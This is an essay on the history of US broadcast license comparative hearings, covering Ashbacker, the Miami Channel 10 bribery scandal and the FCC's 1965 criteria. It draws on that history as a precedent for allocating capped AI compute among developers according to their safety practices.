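# FCC comparative hearings for broadcast licenses as a precedent for allocating AI compute on merit

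## Scarce frequencies, capped compute and four ways to hand out licenses

A comparative hearing was a trial-like proceeding in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US radio and television, compared the merits of qualified applicants for the same license and chose one. The FCC and its predecessor, the Federal Radio Commission, awarded broadcast licenses this way from 1927 until the 1990s. The winner paid nothing for the license but promised to serve the public, and the regulators had to judge which applicant would do that best.

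AI developers train and run models on compute, meaning processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers. A government worried about the most advanced ("frontier") models could set a compute cap, a legal limit on the compute that developers may use for them, and then license shares of the permitted total according to each developer's safety practices. This proposal does not appear to be in force anywhere. Officials who ran such a scheme would be giving away something scarce and valuable to whoever seems to deserve it most, as American broadcast regulators did for nearly seventy years.

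### Why stations need licenses, and what a license permits

A radio receiver picks out a station by its frequency, so it cannot separate two stations that use the same one. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) gives the example of two FM stations in the same area that both transmit on 93.1 megahertz. They disrupt each other, and listeners hear either a garble or whichever station is stronger where they live. Signals weaken with distance, so a station far enough away can use the same frequency harmlessly, and two nearby stations can share one if they broadcast at different hours. The federal statute, *Licenses* in the U.S. Code, therefore directs the FCC to distribute frequencies, hours of operation and power, as well as licenses, fairly among states and communities.

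Two applications are mutually exclusive when the FCC can grant only one of them, because the stations would interfere with each other. The FCC doesn't need to make a comparison when there is only one qualified applicant.

The winner gets the use of a channel for a limited period. The U.S. Congress' *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927) provided for such use "but not the ownership thereof", and the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020) keeps that phrase. Under the modern procedure described in the FCC's *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019), an applicant first needs a construction permit, which requires showing that it is qualified and that its station will not cause objectionable interference. It then usually has three years to build the station, after which it applies for a license to operate for up to eight years. It must seek renewal at the end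 of that term.

The holder also cannot put the frequency to a better-paying use. The economist Hazlett (1998) points out in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that a television station on the UHF band cannot stop broadcasting and carry mobile telephone calls instead. On Hazlett's account, the holder still has a de facto property right to free access to a frequency, within the limits of its authorization.

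### How a free license comes to be worth money

If anyone could open a rival station nearby, competition for advertisers would push a commercial station's profits down toward an ordinary return on its transmitter, studio and staff. Limiting the number of licenses prevents this. The extra profit that a holder earns only because licenses are scarce is called license rent. The economist Harvey Levin estimated in 1980 that rent made up about 80 percent of the total profits of VHF television stations (channels 2 to 13). The figure depends on what counts as an ordinary return, but by any such estimate the license was worth far more than the equipment.

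Suppose a station makes $5 million a year and Levin's share applies, so that $4 million of it is rent. A buyer who wants a 10 percent return and expects the FCC to renew the license routinely would pay about $40 million for the license alone. The original holder, who got the license free, keeps that $40 million. The new owner earns only an ordinary return on what it paid, so a regulator who later tries to recover the rent will take it from someone who bought the license at full price.

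Kwerel and Strack (2001) defend resale in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, an FCC staff paper. They argue that it corrects mistakes in the first assignment and lets licenses move as circumstances change, and that a ban would only hide the windfall, because the holder would still collect it as profit. Resale is more awkward than they allow when licenses are awarded on merit, because an agency that chose an applicant for its owners' qualities may soon find other owners in charge. The communications lawyer Blake (1994) recalls in *FCC Licensing* that the FCC gave credit in hearings to applicants with minority owners, that many such applicants won, and that early changes of ownership were then common.

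Kwerel and Strack think that giving licenses away does not make the service cheaper for the public. A firm charges what the market will bear, whatever it paid for its license, just as a landlord who inherited a building charges the same rent as one who bought the building next door. They report that cellular operators with free licenses charged no less than operators in the same market who had bought theirs. Their paper argues for auctions and gives no figures on this point, though the reasoning is standard economics.

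Giving away a valuable right also attracts rent-seeking, which is spending money or effort to win the right instead of producing something. Three evenly matched applicants for the $40 million license could each justify spending up to $13 million on lawyers, engineers and lobbying, and together they might use up resources worth nearly as much as the license. By contrast, money bid at an auction goes to the government, which can use it for other purposes.

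### The four methods

Hazlett counts four ways in which the United States has assigned rights to use the radio spectrum since 1912.

| Period | Method | Services | Who enforced the rights | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–27 | Priority of use | Private radio users | Department of Commerce; common-law courts | Radio Act of 1912 |
| 1927–84 | Comparative hearing | All | Federal Radio Commission to 1934, then FCC | Radio Act of 1927; Communications Act of 1934 |
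| 1984–94 | Comparative hearing | Broadcasting | FCC | Communications Act of 1934 |
| 1984–94 | Lottery | Most others | FCC | 1981 budget act |
| From 1994 | Comparative hearing | Broadcasting | FCC | Communications Act of 1934 |
| From 1994 | Auction | Most others | FCC | 1993 budget act |

The broadcasting entry from 1994 needs correcting. The FCC froze its pending broadcast hearings early that year, and in 1997 Congress extended auctions to commercial radio and television.

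Under priority of use, the first station to operate on a frequency kept it, much as a homesteader kept land. Hazlett considers this an efficient rule for a period when broadcasters were still discovering uses for the airwaves. The rule broke down in July 1926, when Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, announced that he would no longer enforce it. During the next seven months of open access, some stations sued, and the *Chicago Tribune* won an injunction in Illinois against a station encroaching on the signal of the newspaper's station, WGN.

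In a 1943 case, the Supreme Court treated those months as evidence that radio falls into anarchy without public interest regulation. Hazlett instead sees a working system of property rights that an official had shut down, and argues that Congress stepped in because it feared private claims would become ownership. The injunction gives Hazlett some support, since it shows that courts could at least begin to sort out who was there first. The physics of radio made some rule about who may transmit necessary, but that rule didn't have to involve a hearing.

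Congress nevertheless replaced priority with the public interest standard, under which the regulator grants a license if doing so will serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". In Blake's account, the premise was that the airwaves belong to the public, so the government should license them to the public's greatest benefit. From 1945, when the Supreme Court decided the *Ashbacker* case, mutually exclusive applicants had a right to a comparative hearing before the FCC. The criteria included diversification, which favored applicants who owned few or no other media outlets, and integration, which favored those whose owners promised to manage the station themselves. A contested case could pass from an administrative law judge to a review board, then to the commissioners and finally to a court of appeals. Blake, who had practiced in the field for thirty years, writes that this often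 took more than a decade.

The FCC turned to lotteries because it had more than 1,400 cellular telephone licenses to assign and was unwilling to hold a hearing for each. Congress authorized them in 1981 for services other than broadcasting. Many legislators thought of a lottery as a tie-breaker between equally good applicants, when further comparison would only add delay. Mark Fowler, President Reagan's first FCC chairman, favored lotteries because he distrusted the government's ability to make such choices at all. In practice, the FCC drew from scores of applicants and checked only that the winner met minimum qualifications. Many winners promptly sold their licenses to companies that actually meant to run a telephone system. The lottery thus led to a private auction, with the proceeds going to the lottery winners.

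It was a short step from there to having the government hold the auction itself. Congress approved this in 1993, forty-two years after a student, Leo Herzel, first proposed the idea in print. The first auction, in July 1994, ran for 47 rounds and raised $617 million for ten nationwide licenses for narrowband personal communications services. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that auctions under the 1993 law would bring in $27.0 billion by 2002, far more than it had predicted when the law passed. An auction finds the bidder willing to pay most, who may not be the one who will serve the public best. It leaves public service to the market or to rules that bind every winner.

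### How much, who, and on what terms

All four methods are ways to decide who gets a license. Someone must also decide how much of the resource people may use in total and for what purpose, and what conditions a license holder must meet. People arguing about licensing often conflate these three decisions.

In broadcasting, the FCC settles quantity in two steps. It allocates a band to a type of service, for instance some 400 megahertz to television nationwide, and then allots channels to places, deciding whether Channel 9 will go to Baltimore, Washington or Richmond. It assigns licenses only after that. Even senior officials can confuse assignment with the earlier steps. When the 1994 auction opened, the FCC chairman's chief of staff announced an era in which users of spectrum, rather than the government, would decide what to do with it. Blake objected that the auction had changed only the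 last step, since the FCC still decided what each band was for.

The conditions on a license can also be separated from the method of assigning it. Kwerel and Felker (1985) compared methods of assignment while holding fixed both the rules on who may hold a license and the terms attached to it. Kwerel and Strack later said explicitly that the terms can be exactly the same whether the holder won a hearing, a lottery or an auction. On this view, a regulator who wants some public service from broadcasters should write it into every license and let price or chance decide who holds one.

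Defenders of the hearings replied that the free license gave the regulator its hold over the broadcaster. The economist William Melody argued in 1980 that a market could not achieve the broader objectives of the administrative process. Hazlett rejects that as economics but accepts part of it as a description of politics. The First Amendment kept the FCC from dictating programs openly. The agency could still rely on what people in the trade called "regulation by raised eyebrow", because broadcasters knew their licenses were insecure and took hints.

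The disagreement depends largely on whether the regulator can specify what it wants from license holders and check that they deliver it. If it can, it has little need to compare applicants on that point. Otherwise, it may want to choose holders for their character or competence, but it then has to measure those qualities in the contest itself, where every applicant has a reason to exaggerate them.

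### Compute in the same terms

A compute cap would set the quantity of compute available. A regulator would then have to divide that compute among developers, which is assignment, and attach conditions such as outside testing or protection against model theft. A safety-conditioned compute license combines assignment and conditions. It permits a developer to use a share of the capped compute, and the regulator decides whether to grant that share, or how large to make it, based on the developer's safety practices.

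How closely a scheme ties compute allocation to safety assessment depends on its design. A regulator could make an adequate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is below a stated level, a condition for every developer and divide the compute by some other method. Or it could rank the safety cases and give the largest share to the developer with the best one, which is the only one of the two designs that recreates the comparative hearing.

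Capped compute would be scarce by law alone, whereas spectrum is scarce because of both physics and regulation. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, but regulators also decide how many stations to permit and how narrowly each may use its channel. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) stress this regulatory scarcity in their study of Coase, the economist whose 1959 article made the case for pricing frequencies. Chips are expensive and supplies run short, but prices already ration them and factories can make more. The reason for a cap would be danger to everyone else, since two companies can train models at the same time without interfering with each other.

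Applications for compute would conflict only when the requests added up to more than the cap, and even then the regulator could give every applicant something, whereas a single channel in one town normally goes to one station. The contests would therefore be less all-or-nothing than the FCC's, though developers would still have reason to fight over each percentage point. Losers could also lobby for a higher cap, a remedy that no rejected broadcaster had in quite the same form. A cap tight enough to matter would create license rent, since the right to train a frontier model would be worth more than it costs to hire the chips.

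Most current proposals don't include such a contest. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes that every frontier company reserve the same minimum fractions of its own compute for outside customers and for safety research. It warns that case-by-case risk assessments would give a hostile government more room to punish a company it disliked. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses a plan that suggests cap-and-trade for consumer chips, with holders buying and selling permits under a fixed total.

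For a scheme that did rank developers, the broadcast record offers evidence on whether judging applicants on merit works when the prize is valuable and merit is hard to measure. Blake's recollections suggest how these two difficulties compound each other. Once the FCC had made its criteria clear, applicants shaped themselves to meet them and became so alike that the agency was deciding cases on trivial differences. One applicant gained an advantage by promising more restrooms than its rival. A compute regulator would have to judge how carefully a company will handle a model it has not yet built, which is at least as hard to measure.

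## 1927 to 1964: the public interest standard, the right to a hearing and the television scandals

### Two accounts of the public interest test

Hoover gave up policing the airwaves in July 1926 because the courts had left him little power to do it. Congress had written the Radio Act of 1912 for wireless telegraphy, and an appeals court held in 1923 that the act required him to license any eligible applicant, though he could still choose the wavelength. Hoover limited a Chicago station owned by Zenith, a manufacturer, to two hours a week. Zenith then moved the station to another frequency without permission, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926 a federal judge ruled that the act gave Hoover no authority to impose such limits, and the Justice Department agreed. Nearly 200 new stations went on the air before Congress passed a new law in February 1927.

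The Radio Act of 1927 gave licensing to the five-member Federal Radio Commission, which Congress expected to finish the job within a year. The commissioners' main test for choosing among stations was the public interest standard, whose key phrase Congress adapted from public utility law. A utility regulator asks whether a district needs a second railroad or power line, but that question does little to help a commission choose among three companies that want to build a station the town needs.

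The Communications Act of 1934 kept the public interest standard and made the FCC responsible for applying it. The agency then had seven commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. Both the 1934 act and the Radio Act of 1927 forbade censorship, so the commissioners had to predict whether a station would serve its listeners but could not dictate what it broadcast. In *FCC*, Ray (1990), who ran the agency's complaints division for seventeen years, quotes former chairman Newton Minow's complaint that nobody had ever satisfactorily defined the phrase "public interest".

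The 1927 act is usually explained as Congress's attempt to end the chaos on the air, and Justice Felix Frankfurter adopted that explanation in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision on network broadcasting. It accounts well for the timing, since radio bills had failed in Congress for years before stations began drowning each other out. It explains less well why Congress left the choice of stations to officials' judgment and charged nothing for the licenses.

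Hazlett sees broadcast licensing as a bargain. Station owners got free use of a frequency and protection from new competitors. In return, politicians and regulators got informal influence over programs, which the trade called "regulation by raised eyebrow."

Some of the evidence supports the bargain explanation better than the chaos explanation. Three weeks after the *Chicago Tribune* won its injunction, Congress passed a stopgap resolution requiring license holders to waive any claim to a frequency, which supports Hazlett's point about the fear of ownership. Congress also had chances to charge for licenses, but Hazlett lists three proposals that did not become law: a fee proposal from an American Bar Association committee in 1927, a schedule that the Federal Radio Commission drew up in 1929 based on each station's power and hours, and a fee bill that passed the House of Representatives in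 1932.

A fee doesn't choose between two applicants, though, so the failure of these proposals does little to explain why Congress wanted officials to choose. It is also easier to show that the law protected incumbents than that it was meant to. Broadcasters endorsed a public interest test at Hoover's 1925 radio conference, but they could have done so because they expected to pass it or because they were tired of interference. I think neither account is the whole story. The chaos made some law urgent, and the bargain helps explain why this one lasted.

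### Two Michigan stations and one frequency

Congress did not say in either act what the regulator should do when two acceptable applicants wanted the same frequency. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945).

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company asked the FCC for permission to build a 250-watt station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilocycles. In May, before the FCC had acted, the Ashbacker company asked to change the frequency of its station in nearby Muskegon, WKBZ, from 1490 kilocycles to 1230. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". On June 27 it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing, after examining the papers, and set Ashbacker's for a hearing.

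Ashbacker protested. The FCC replied that it had not rejected Ashbacker's application, and that the company could still show at its hearing that it would serve the public better than Fetzer. The appeals court in Washington dismissed Ashbacker's appeal without an opinion, and the company went to the Supreme Court.

Under the same section of the 1934 act, the FCC could grant an application without a hearing if it found, on examination, that the grant would serve the public interest, but it had to offer a hearing before denying one. When only one of two applications could succeed, granting the first in practice meant denying the second, although the two provisions, read separately, seemed to permit what the FCC had done.

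Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority, gave two reasons why the hearing the FCC offered Ashbacker was worthless. First, under the FCC's notice, Ashbacker would lose unless it prevailed on every listed issue, and the FCC had already ruled against it on one of them, the interference its station would cause to Fetzer's. Second, Fetzer now held the permit, which a better notice would not have changed. Ashbacker had applied for a vacant frequency but would have to argue, in effect, for taking an occupied one away from Fetzer. The FCC's own precedents showed how hard that was for a newcomer.

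Frankfurter dissented, joined by Justice Wiley Rutledge. He thought the Court should assume that the FCC had weighed both applications on paper before it chose, and he objected to forcing courtroom procedure on an agency that Congress had created to be more flexible than a court. The figures in his dissent, added up, show that the FCC repeatedly granted conflicting applications without a hearing. It considered 477 applications in fiscal years 1941 to 1945, and 189 of them conflicted with others. It granted 22 of those 189 without a hearing and 14 after one.

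Even Frankfurter conceded that the hearing, as the FCC had framed it, would be a mere formality. He would have ordered a proper one but let Fetzer keep its grant in the meantime. So the justices disagreed about whether a comparison can be fair once one applicant already has the grant. I think most readers of the later renewal cases would agree with the majority, but its ruling meant that any genuine applicant, however weak its claim, could force a full hearing by filing for a frequency that someone else wanted. Douglas hinted at one limit when he remarked that the FCC had no deadline for rival applications.

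The decision gave applicants a right to a comparison without settling what the FCC should compare. Douglas wrote that the case involved "only a matter of procedure" and left the wisdom of the policy to Congress.

### The course of a hearing

After *Ashbacker*, a contest began when the FCC found that two or more applications were mutually exclusive. The staff checked that each applicant met the legal, financial and technical minimums. The commissioners then ordered a joint hearing and listed the issues on which the parties could offer evidence. These normally included which proposal would best serve the public interest.

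A hearing examiner, an FCC employee with some independence from the commissioners, presided much like a judge in a trial without a jury. Each applicant submitted exhibits on its owners, finances, studio plans and proposed programs, and its lawyers cross-examined the other applicants' witnesses. The examiner then wrote an initial decision naming a winner. That decision became final unless someone appealed, and applicants who were denied a valuable channel had a strong reason to appeal.

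The appeal went to the full commission, which heard oral argument and could make its own ranking of the applicants. From the early 1960s, some appeals went first to a review board of three senior staff members. After the commissioners voted, the staff drafted the opinion explaining why. James Landis, who had chaired two federal agencies, objected to this practice across the agencies in his *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* (1960), a review John F. Kennedy had requested before taking office. Landis reported a general belief, which he thought well founded, that the officials who cast the votes rarely read the lawyers' briefs, the examiner's findings or the relevant parts of the record.

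A losing applicant could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that handles most challenges to the FCC. The judges could uphold the decision or send it back, but they did not choose the winner themselves. The Supreme Court could review their rulings but took few such cases.

The hearings were slow and expensive. Landis calculated that a party would pay about $20,000 to obtain a 20,000-page record, before paying any lawyers, engineers or accountants. Ray says some long cases cost the parties millions of dollars in total. Landis concluded that in many situations the costs practically excluded small businesses. Applicants therefore had to be able to pay for a hearing, although this was not among the official criteria for choosing the best one.

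He also thought the commissioners could not plead overwork. Excluding dismissals and cases in which the examiner's decision became final, they decided only 32 cases in fiscal 1959, all of them about broadcast licenses. After the examiner had reported, they took six to twelve months to act in nine of these cases and one to two years in another ten.

### Miami's Channel 10

The FCC stopped issuing new television licenses in September 1948 while it planned channels nationwide, and it lifted the freeze in April 1952. The plan gave Miami four channels in the VHF band, which ordinary sets could receive, and two in the UHF band, which most could not. One VHF channel was already in use and the FCC reserved another for education, which left Channels 7 and 10 for commercial applicants. Those who lost the contests for these channels could not expect to run a profitable UHF station instead. Two UHF stations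 were serving the area by the mid-1950s, and both had shut down by May 1958, after other companies won the two VHF channels.

Four companies competed in the Channel 10 hearing, which opened in January 1954. A. Frank Katzentine, a former mayor of Miami Beach, applied through his radio station, WKAT. Public Service Television belonged to National Airlines, whose founder, George Baker, promised to televise government meetings and carry religious programs for free. North Dade Video was a local group whose vice president had chaired the county school board. L. B. Wilson, Inc. ran a radio station in Cincinnati. Its founder, who kept a home in Miami Beach, died during the case.

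In March 1955 the examiner, Herbert Sharfman, recommended WKAT for its local ties, its part in community life and its broadcasting experience. On February 8, 1957, the FCC overruled him and chose National. Four of the seven commissioners voted for the airline, two voted for other applicants and one abstained. The majority credited National with integration, because its owners would help manage the station, and judged it equal to WKAT and North Dade on several other points, including programs and diversification. The majority also counted Wilson's death against his company.

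Nothing in that opinion would have seemed odd to a reader, but more than two weeks before the vote, the trade weekly *Broadcasting* had reported that a decision in National's favor was already written. In January 1958 the columnist Drew Pearson alleged that Thurman Whiteside, a Miami lawyer, had paid Commissioner Richard Mack several thousand dollars, and that Mack had promised Whiteside he would vote for the airline.

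Bernard Schwartz, a law professor, was then chief counsel to a House subcommittee investigating the regulatory agencies. The subcommittee dismissed him in February after he accused members of covering up for the White House. Schwartz then repeated Pearson's charges under oath and called Whiteside a "fixer". He alleged that Mack had sold his vote for $2,650, according to a later summary in Broadcasting Telecasting (1958).

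Whiteside, an old friend of Mack's, admitted that he had spoken to Mack on National's behalf and had lent him money. Broadcasting Telecasting (1958) reported his testimony about interest-free loans of $7,830 going back to 1950, of which Mack still owed $250. Whiteside later gave a total of $10,900, in 17 loans over eight years. The $2,650 was the amount he had lent since Mack joined the FCC. Mack also had a stake in an insurance agency with business ties to the new station. Broadcasting Telecasting's *Not Guilty, Won't Quit, Says Mack* (1958) reported Mack's denial that he had sold his vote, but he had resigned by the magazine's next issue.

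Applicants other than National also made ex parte contacts, which are approaches to a decision-maker about a pending case without the other parties present. Katzentine had heard that Mack was committed to National and visited him twice "to get him unpledged", as Katzentine put it. He also enlisted Senator Estes Kefauver, who got executives of the local power company to speak in his favor. North Dade paid a former commissioner $2,000 to explain to a sitting commissioner and two congressmen why an airline should not own a television station in its home market. The former commissioner called the conversation academic, and the sitting commissioner did not vote.

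Katzentine's friends all testified that they had asked Mack only to decide on the merits. Horace Stern, a retired Pennsylvania judge whom the FCC appointed to rehear the case, thought it naive to believe that. In December 1958 he recommended canceling National's grant. He found that Mack was the only commissioner influenced by lobbying, and he criticized three of the applicants without disqualifying them.

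In July 1960 the FCC went further, canceling the grant and disqualifying National's company, WKAT and North Dade. The D.C. Circuit approved the order in *Wkat, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1961). Judge E. Barrett Prettyman wrote that in an ordinary case an applicant's promised service to the public might outweigh its misconduct, but that anyone who secretly tried to influence the decision itself was "fortunate if he loses no more than the matter involved in that proceeding".

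That left L. B. Wilson, against which nobody had found any irregularity. Evidently applying the lesson of *Ashbacker*, the FCC gave it a license for only four months, so that new applicants could compete before Wilson built up an incumbent's advantage. Wilson's station replaced National's on November 20, 1961. National's company applied again, but the FCC returned its application, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Public Service Television Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. Three other companies competed with Wilson. An examiner preferred one of them, but the FCC overruled that examiner too and chose Wilson in 1964.

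The contest had begun in 1953, as the D.C. Circuit noted when the losers took it back to court. After eleven years the channel went to Wilson's company, the only one of the four original applicants that had not acted improperly. Neither the examiner in 1955 nor the commissioners in 1957 had thought it the best of the four. The award still drew a complaint of favoritism. Pearson pointed out that the publisher of *Broadcasting*, who was close to the commissioners, owned part of the company. His stake is also a reason for caution in using the magazine's coverage of the affair.

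The criminal case ended without a conviction. A grand jury indicted Mack and Whiteside in September 1958, and their fourteen-week trial ended in a hung jury because one juror held out against a guilty verdict. Mack was too ill to face a second trial, and the next jury acquitted Whiteside. Three of the four applicants are known to have made improper approaches, and Mack is known to have taken money from a man who was lobbying him, but nobody proved in court that the money bought his vote. It is also uncertain whether his vote changed the outcome, because National would still have led by three to two if Mack had stood aside.

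### What investigators found in other cases

Miami was unusual in how much became public. By June 1958 the House subcommittee's chief counsel had found evidence of ex parte contacts in almost every major television case the FCC had decided. The owners of Miami's Channel 7 also lost their license. In Boston, questions about private dealings with commissioners reopened the fight over Channel 5, the subject of the D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1958).

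The evidence mostly shows that private contacts took place, not that they bought decisions. Landis judged the FCC more susceptible to private approaches than any other agency and "far too subservient" to the congressional subcommittees that oversaw it. But he called one commissioner's appointment diary strong inferential proof, not definitive proof, of what such meetings could involve. He also saw drawbacks to banning all private contact. Commissioners who met the industry only in formal proceedings would lose much of the expertise that justified having a commission, and a mayor who calls about a local station may have something useful to tell them.

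Congress did a poor job of supervising the FCC in any case. Oren Harris, the Arkansas Democrat who took over the House inquiry, had acquired an interest in a broadcasting company while responsible for overseeing the agency. The journalist Clark Mollenhoff, who covered the scandals, makes this point in his foreword to Ray's book.

Mollenhoff's other example is Lyndon Johnson. In 1943, when Johnson was a congressman, his wife, Lady Bird, bought KTBC, a struggling radio station in Austin, Texas, for $17,500. The FCC approved the purchase and later let the station broadcast for longer hours, at higher power and on a better frequency. In 1952, when Johnson was a senator, the FCC granted her company Channel 7, the only VHF television channel in Austin. Mollenhoff writes that Johnson used his political and network connections to build a broadcasting empire worth more than $50 million.

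The purchase, the favorable rulings and the family's wealth are matters of record. Johnson's influence on the FCC is an inference from them, though a reasonable one, since officials would have known that his wife owned the station even if he never contacted them. Whether influence explains the television grant is less clear. Comparative hearings could protect the public only when rivals applied, and none appears to have applied for Channel 7, so the FCC had no one to compare the Johnsons with and no reason to hold a hearing. Other companies may have thought it useless to challenge a senator, or they may have doubted that television would be profitable in a city of Austin's size.

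### Criteria that moved with the winner

Besides bribery and pressure, the hearings drew a second complaint, which would have applied even if every commissioner had been honest. Three prominent lawyers made it within four years.

Schwartz published his account in 1959, after leaving the subcommittee and the same year as Coase's article. He had reviewed some sixty contested television cases and found the FCC disturbingly inconsistent in applying its own criteria. "Whim and caprice seem to be the guides", he wrote. He argued that the commissioners could juggle the criteria to reach almost any result and leave the staff to justify it. Louis Jaffe, who taught administrative law at Harvard, also thought the standards could be manipulated endlessly.

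A contest for a Denver television channel shows how much discretion the comparative process allowed. According to the decision, quoted in Broadcasting Telecasting (1954), one applicant, Denver Television, owned no other stations. Its rival, Aladdin, already ran a radio station in the city, and Aladdin's stockholders had substantial interests in several others. Diversification therefore favored Denver Television, which would have won if the two had been equal in other ways. But Aladdin was judged superior on every other point where they differed, and the decision held that this "clearly outweighs" Denver Television's advantage. That judgment may have been right, but the decision gave readers no scale for checking it, and the same findings could have been used to justify the opposite result.

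Schwartz had just fought a bitter public battle over the FCC and was not a neutral observer. Some of what he found also has an innocent explanation. Applicants differ in many ways, and an honest panel that weighs experience heavily in one town may weigh local ownership heavily in another because the candidates and the towns are different. Proving caprice would require two similar cases decided in opposite ways, or a stated set of weights that the commissioners ignored. The FCC had stated no weights, which made the charge hard both to prove and to rebut.

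The lack of fixed weights for the criteria also made corruption hard to detect. In the Miami case, Sharfman and the commissioners worked from the same hearing record and made respectable arguments for different winners. If the rules had set the weight of integration relative to local ties and experience, Mack's colleagues or the appeals court might have noticed that the award to National did not follow from them. Instead, the public learned about Whiteside from a newspaper column.

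Landis was blunter than Schwartz. He wrote that in broadcast cases "no criteria for decision have evolved". The commissioners recited criteria, but he called these "patently not the grounds motivating decision" and said anonymous opinion writers picked whichever ones supported the result. He offered no count of cases and relied on his own experience and conversations with other insiders, but his judgment agrees with what Schwartz found by reading the opinions.

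Landis also explained why the hearings generated so much paper. Applicants couldn't tell which standard would matter, so they had to submit evidence on all of them. Programs were the worst example, because applicants promised schedules of high moral and ethical tone and then broadcast something that bore no reasonable resemblance to them. The FCC knew this and overlooked the difference at renewal. Landis called these "Alice-in-Wonderland procedures". An applicant that made modest, truthful promises would have put itself at a disadvantage.

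He blamed the FCC's failings on the quality of its commissioners, and his remedy was mostly better people and stronger leadership. But he also thought that licensing involved planning and that the agencies had forced it too rigidly into the form of a trial. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, put more weight on the rules. He had come to the bench with vast practical experience of how such agencies worked (Randolph 1999), and his 1962 Holmes Lecture at Harvard was titled "The Federal Administrative Agencies: The Need for Better Definition of Standards". Friendly wanted agencies to define their standards clearly enough for people to predict decisions and for courts to review them, and the FCC's comparative cases were among his main examples of failure.

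Friendly still had some sympathy for the commissioners. He likened their task to asking the board of the Metropolitan Opera to choose its opening-night soprano after a public hearing and to justify the choice in a reasoned opinion. The board could no doubt choose sensibly, but it would struggle to write down a rule that produced its choice. In 1965 the FCC tried to write such a rule for choosing among license applicants.

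## 1965 to 1981: written criteria and the problem of weighing unlike merits

The FCC adopted its Policy Statement on Comparative Broadcast Hearings on July 28, 1965, hoping to make its decisions clearer and its hearings shorter. Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit later explained that the agency had come under heavy pressure for specific criteria as unassigned frequencies grew scarcer. In the statement, reprinted in *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984), the FCC listed its existing criteria in one place, said which mattered most, and refused to hear routine evidence on some of them. It denied that it was adopting new criteria.

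### The factors and what counted as evidence

The FCC named two objectives, which were to provide "the best practicable service to the public" and to spread control of the mass media as widely as possible. Under these it set out the factors that would decide a hearing. KPMG's *History of the Broadcast License Application Process* (2000), which the accounting firm wrote for the FCC, lists seven.

Diversification, "a factor of primary significance", served the second objective. An applicant lost ground for the stations and newspapers its owners already held, and lost more if they controlled an outlet completely, if it was in or near the town where they were applying, or if it had a large regional or national audience. The FCC ignored trivial holdings. In a 1967 case it listed six stations in Columbus, Cleveland and Knoxville that belonged to one applicant, Peoples. It gave no weight to the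 minority stake that two owners of the rival applicant, Farragut, had in a small daytime radio station in Lancaster, New York.

The FCC gave integration, which came under the first objective, "substantial importance". It reasoned that owners who worked at a station would notice what the town needed. Applicants submitted evidence of which owners would work there, in what jobs and for how many hours. A full-time general manager or program director earned far more credit than a part-time adviser. Living locally, taking part in civic life and having broadcast experience added to the credit, and even a promise to move to the town earned a little. Much of this evidence was about what owners planned to do. A federal court struck down the criterion in 1993.

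The FCC largely stopped comparing program proposals, which Landis had ridiculed, because it had noticed that rival applicants submitted much the same schedules. Anyone who wanted to argue about programs, staffing or studios first had to petition and show a significant difference between the applicants. This shortened the record, but hearings held to find the best service for the public would usually take no evidence on what would be broadcast.

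The FCC considered an applicant's past broadcast record only if it was unusually good or unusually bad. Owners got no credit for keeping their promises but could be marked down for breaking them. An unusually good record counted for less if the owner had earned it by running a station in person and did not plan to do so again. The FCC treated efficient use of the frequency as an engineering question, mostly about how many people lived within reach of the signal.

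Serious misconduct could disqualify an applicant, and lesser misconduct could bring "substantial demerits". The FCC took evidence on character only after making it a formal issue in the case, because it did not want applicants to use hearings to search for rivals' "minor blemishes". Under the last category, "other factors", applicants could petition to raise anything else significant. According to KPMG, such petitions became so common that the FCC once had a separate board to rule on them.

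The examiner compared the applicants on each factor and gave the better ones a merit or preference, usually with an adjective to indicate its size. *Multicriteria Choice Processes*, a 1979 law review article by Matthew Spitzer, cites a decision in which the FCC called some preferences "small" and others "substantial". The FCC gave no method for the last step, which was to weigh a substantial preference on one factor against, say, two small ones on others. It wrote that the criteria "cannot be assigned absolute values", and it warned that its views might change as commissioners came and went.

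### One record, three possible winners

Suppose three applicants want the same channel, and everyone agrees on their scores out of ten on three of the factors. The first applicant's owners have almost no other media interests but will leave the station mostly to a hired manager. The third's owners will run the station themselves but also own a local newspaper. The second is in between on those two factors and has the best signal coverage.

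| Applicant | Diversification | Integration | Coverage | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Third | 4 | 9 | 6 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 7.4 |

Each applicant's total is the weighted sum of its scores. The second applicant wins if the weights are equal, the first wins if diversification gets most of the weight, and the third wins if integration does.

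Less lopsided weights can also change the result. If coverage stays at 0.2 and diversification and integration share the other 0.8, the third applicant wins when diversification gets less than 0.35, the first wins when it gets more than about 0.47, and the second wins in between. Two honest commissioners could easily differ enough in their weights to choose different winners without knowing that their weights differed.

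The FCC's wording counts against the third applicant, who can win only if integration outweighs diversification, because diversification's "primary significance" sounds weightier than integration's "substantial importance". But the wording doesn't decide between the first and second applicants, and even the order of the two factors was uncertain. Spitzer cites the legal scholar Robert Anthony, who pointed out that the FCC had never said which of its important factors should prevail when they conflicted, and that supposedly lesser factors sometimes overrode them.

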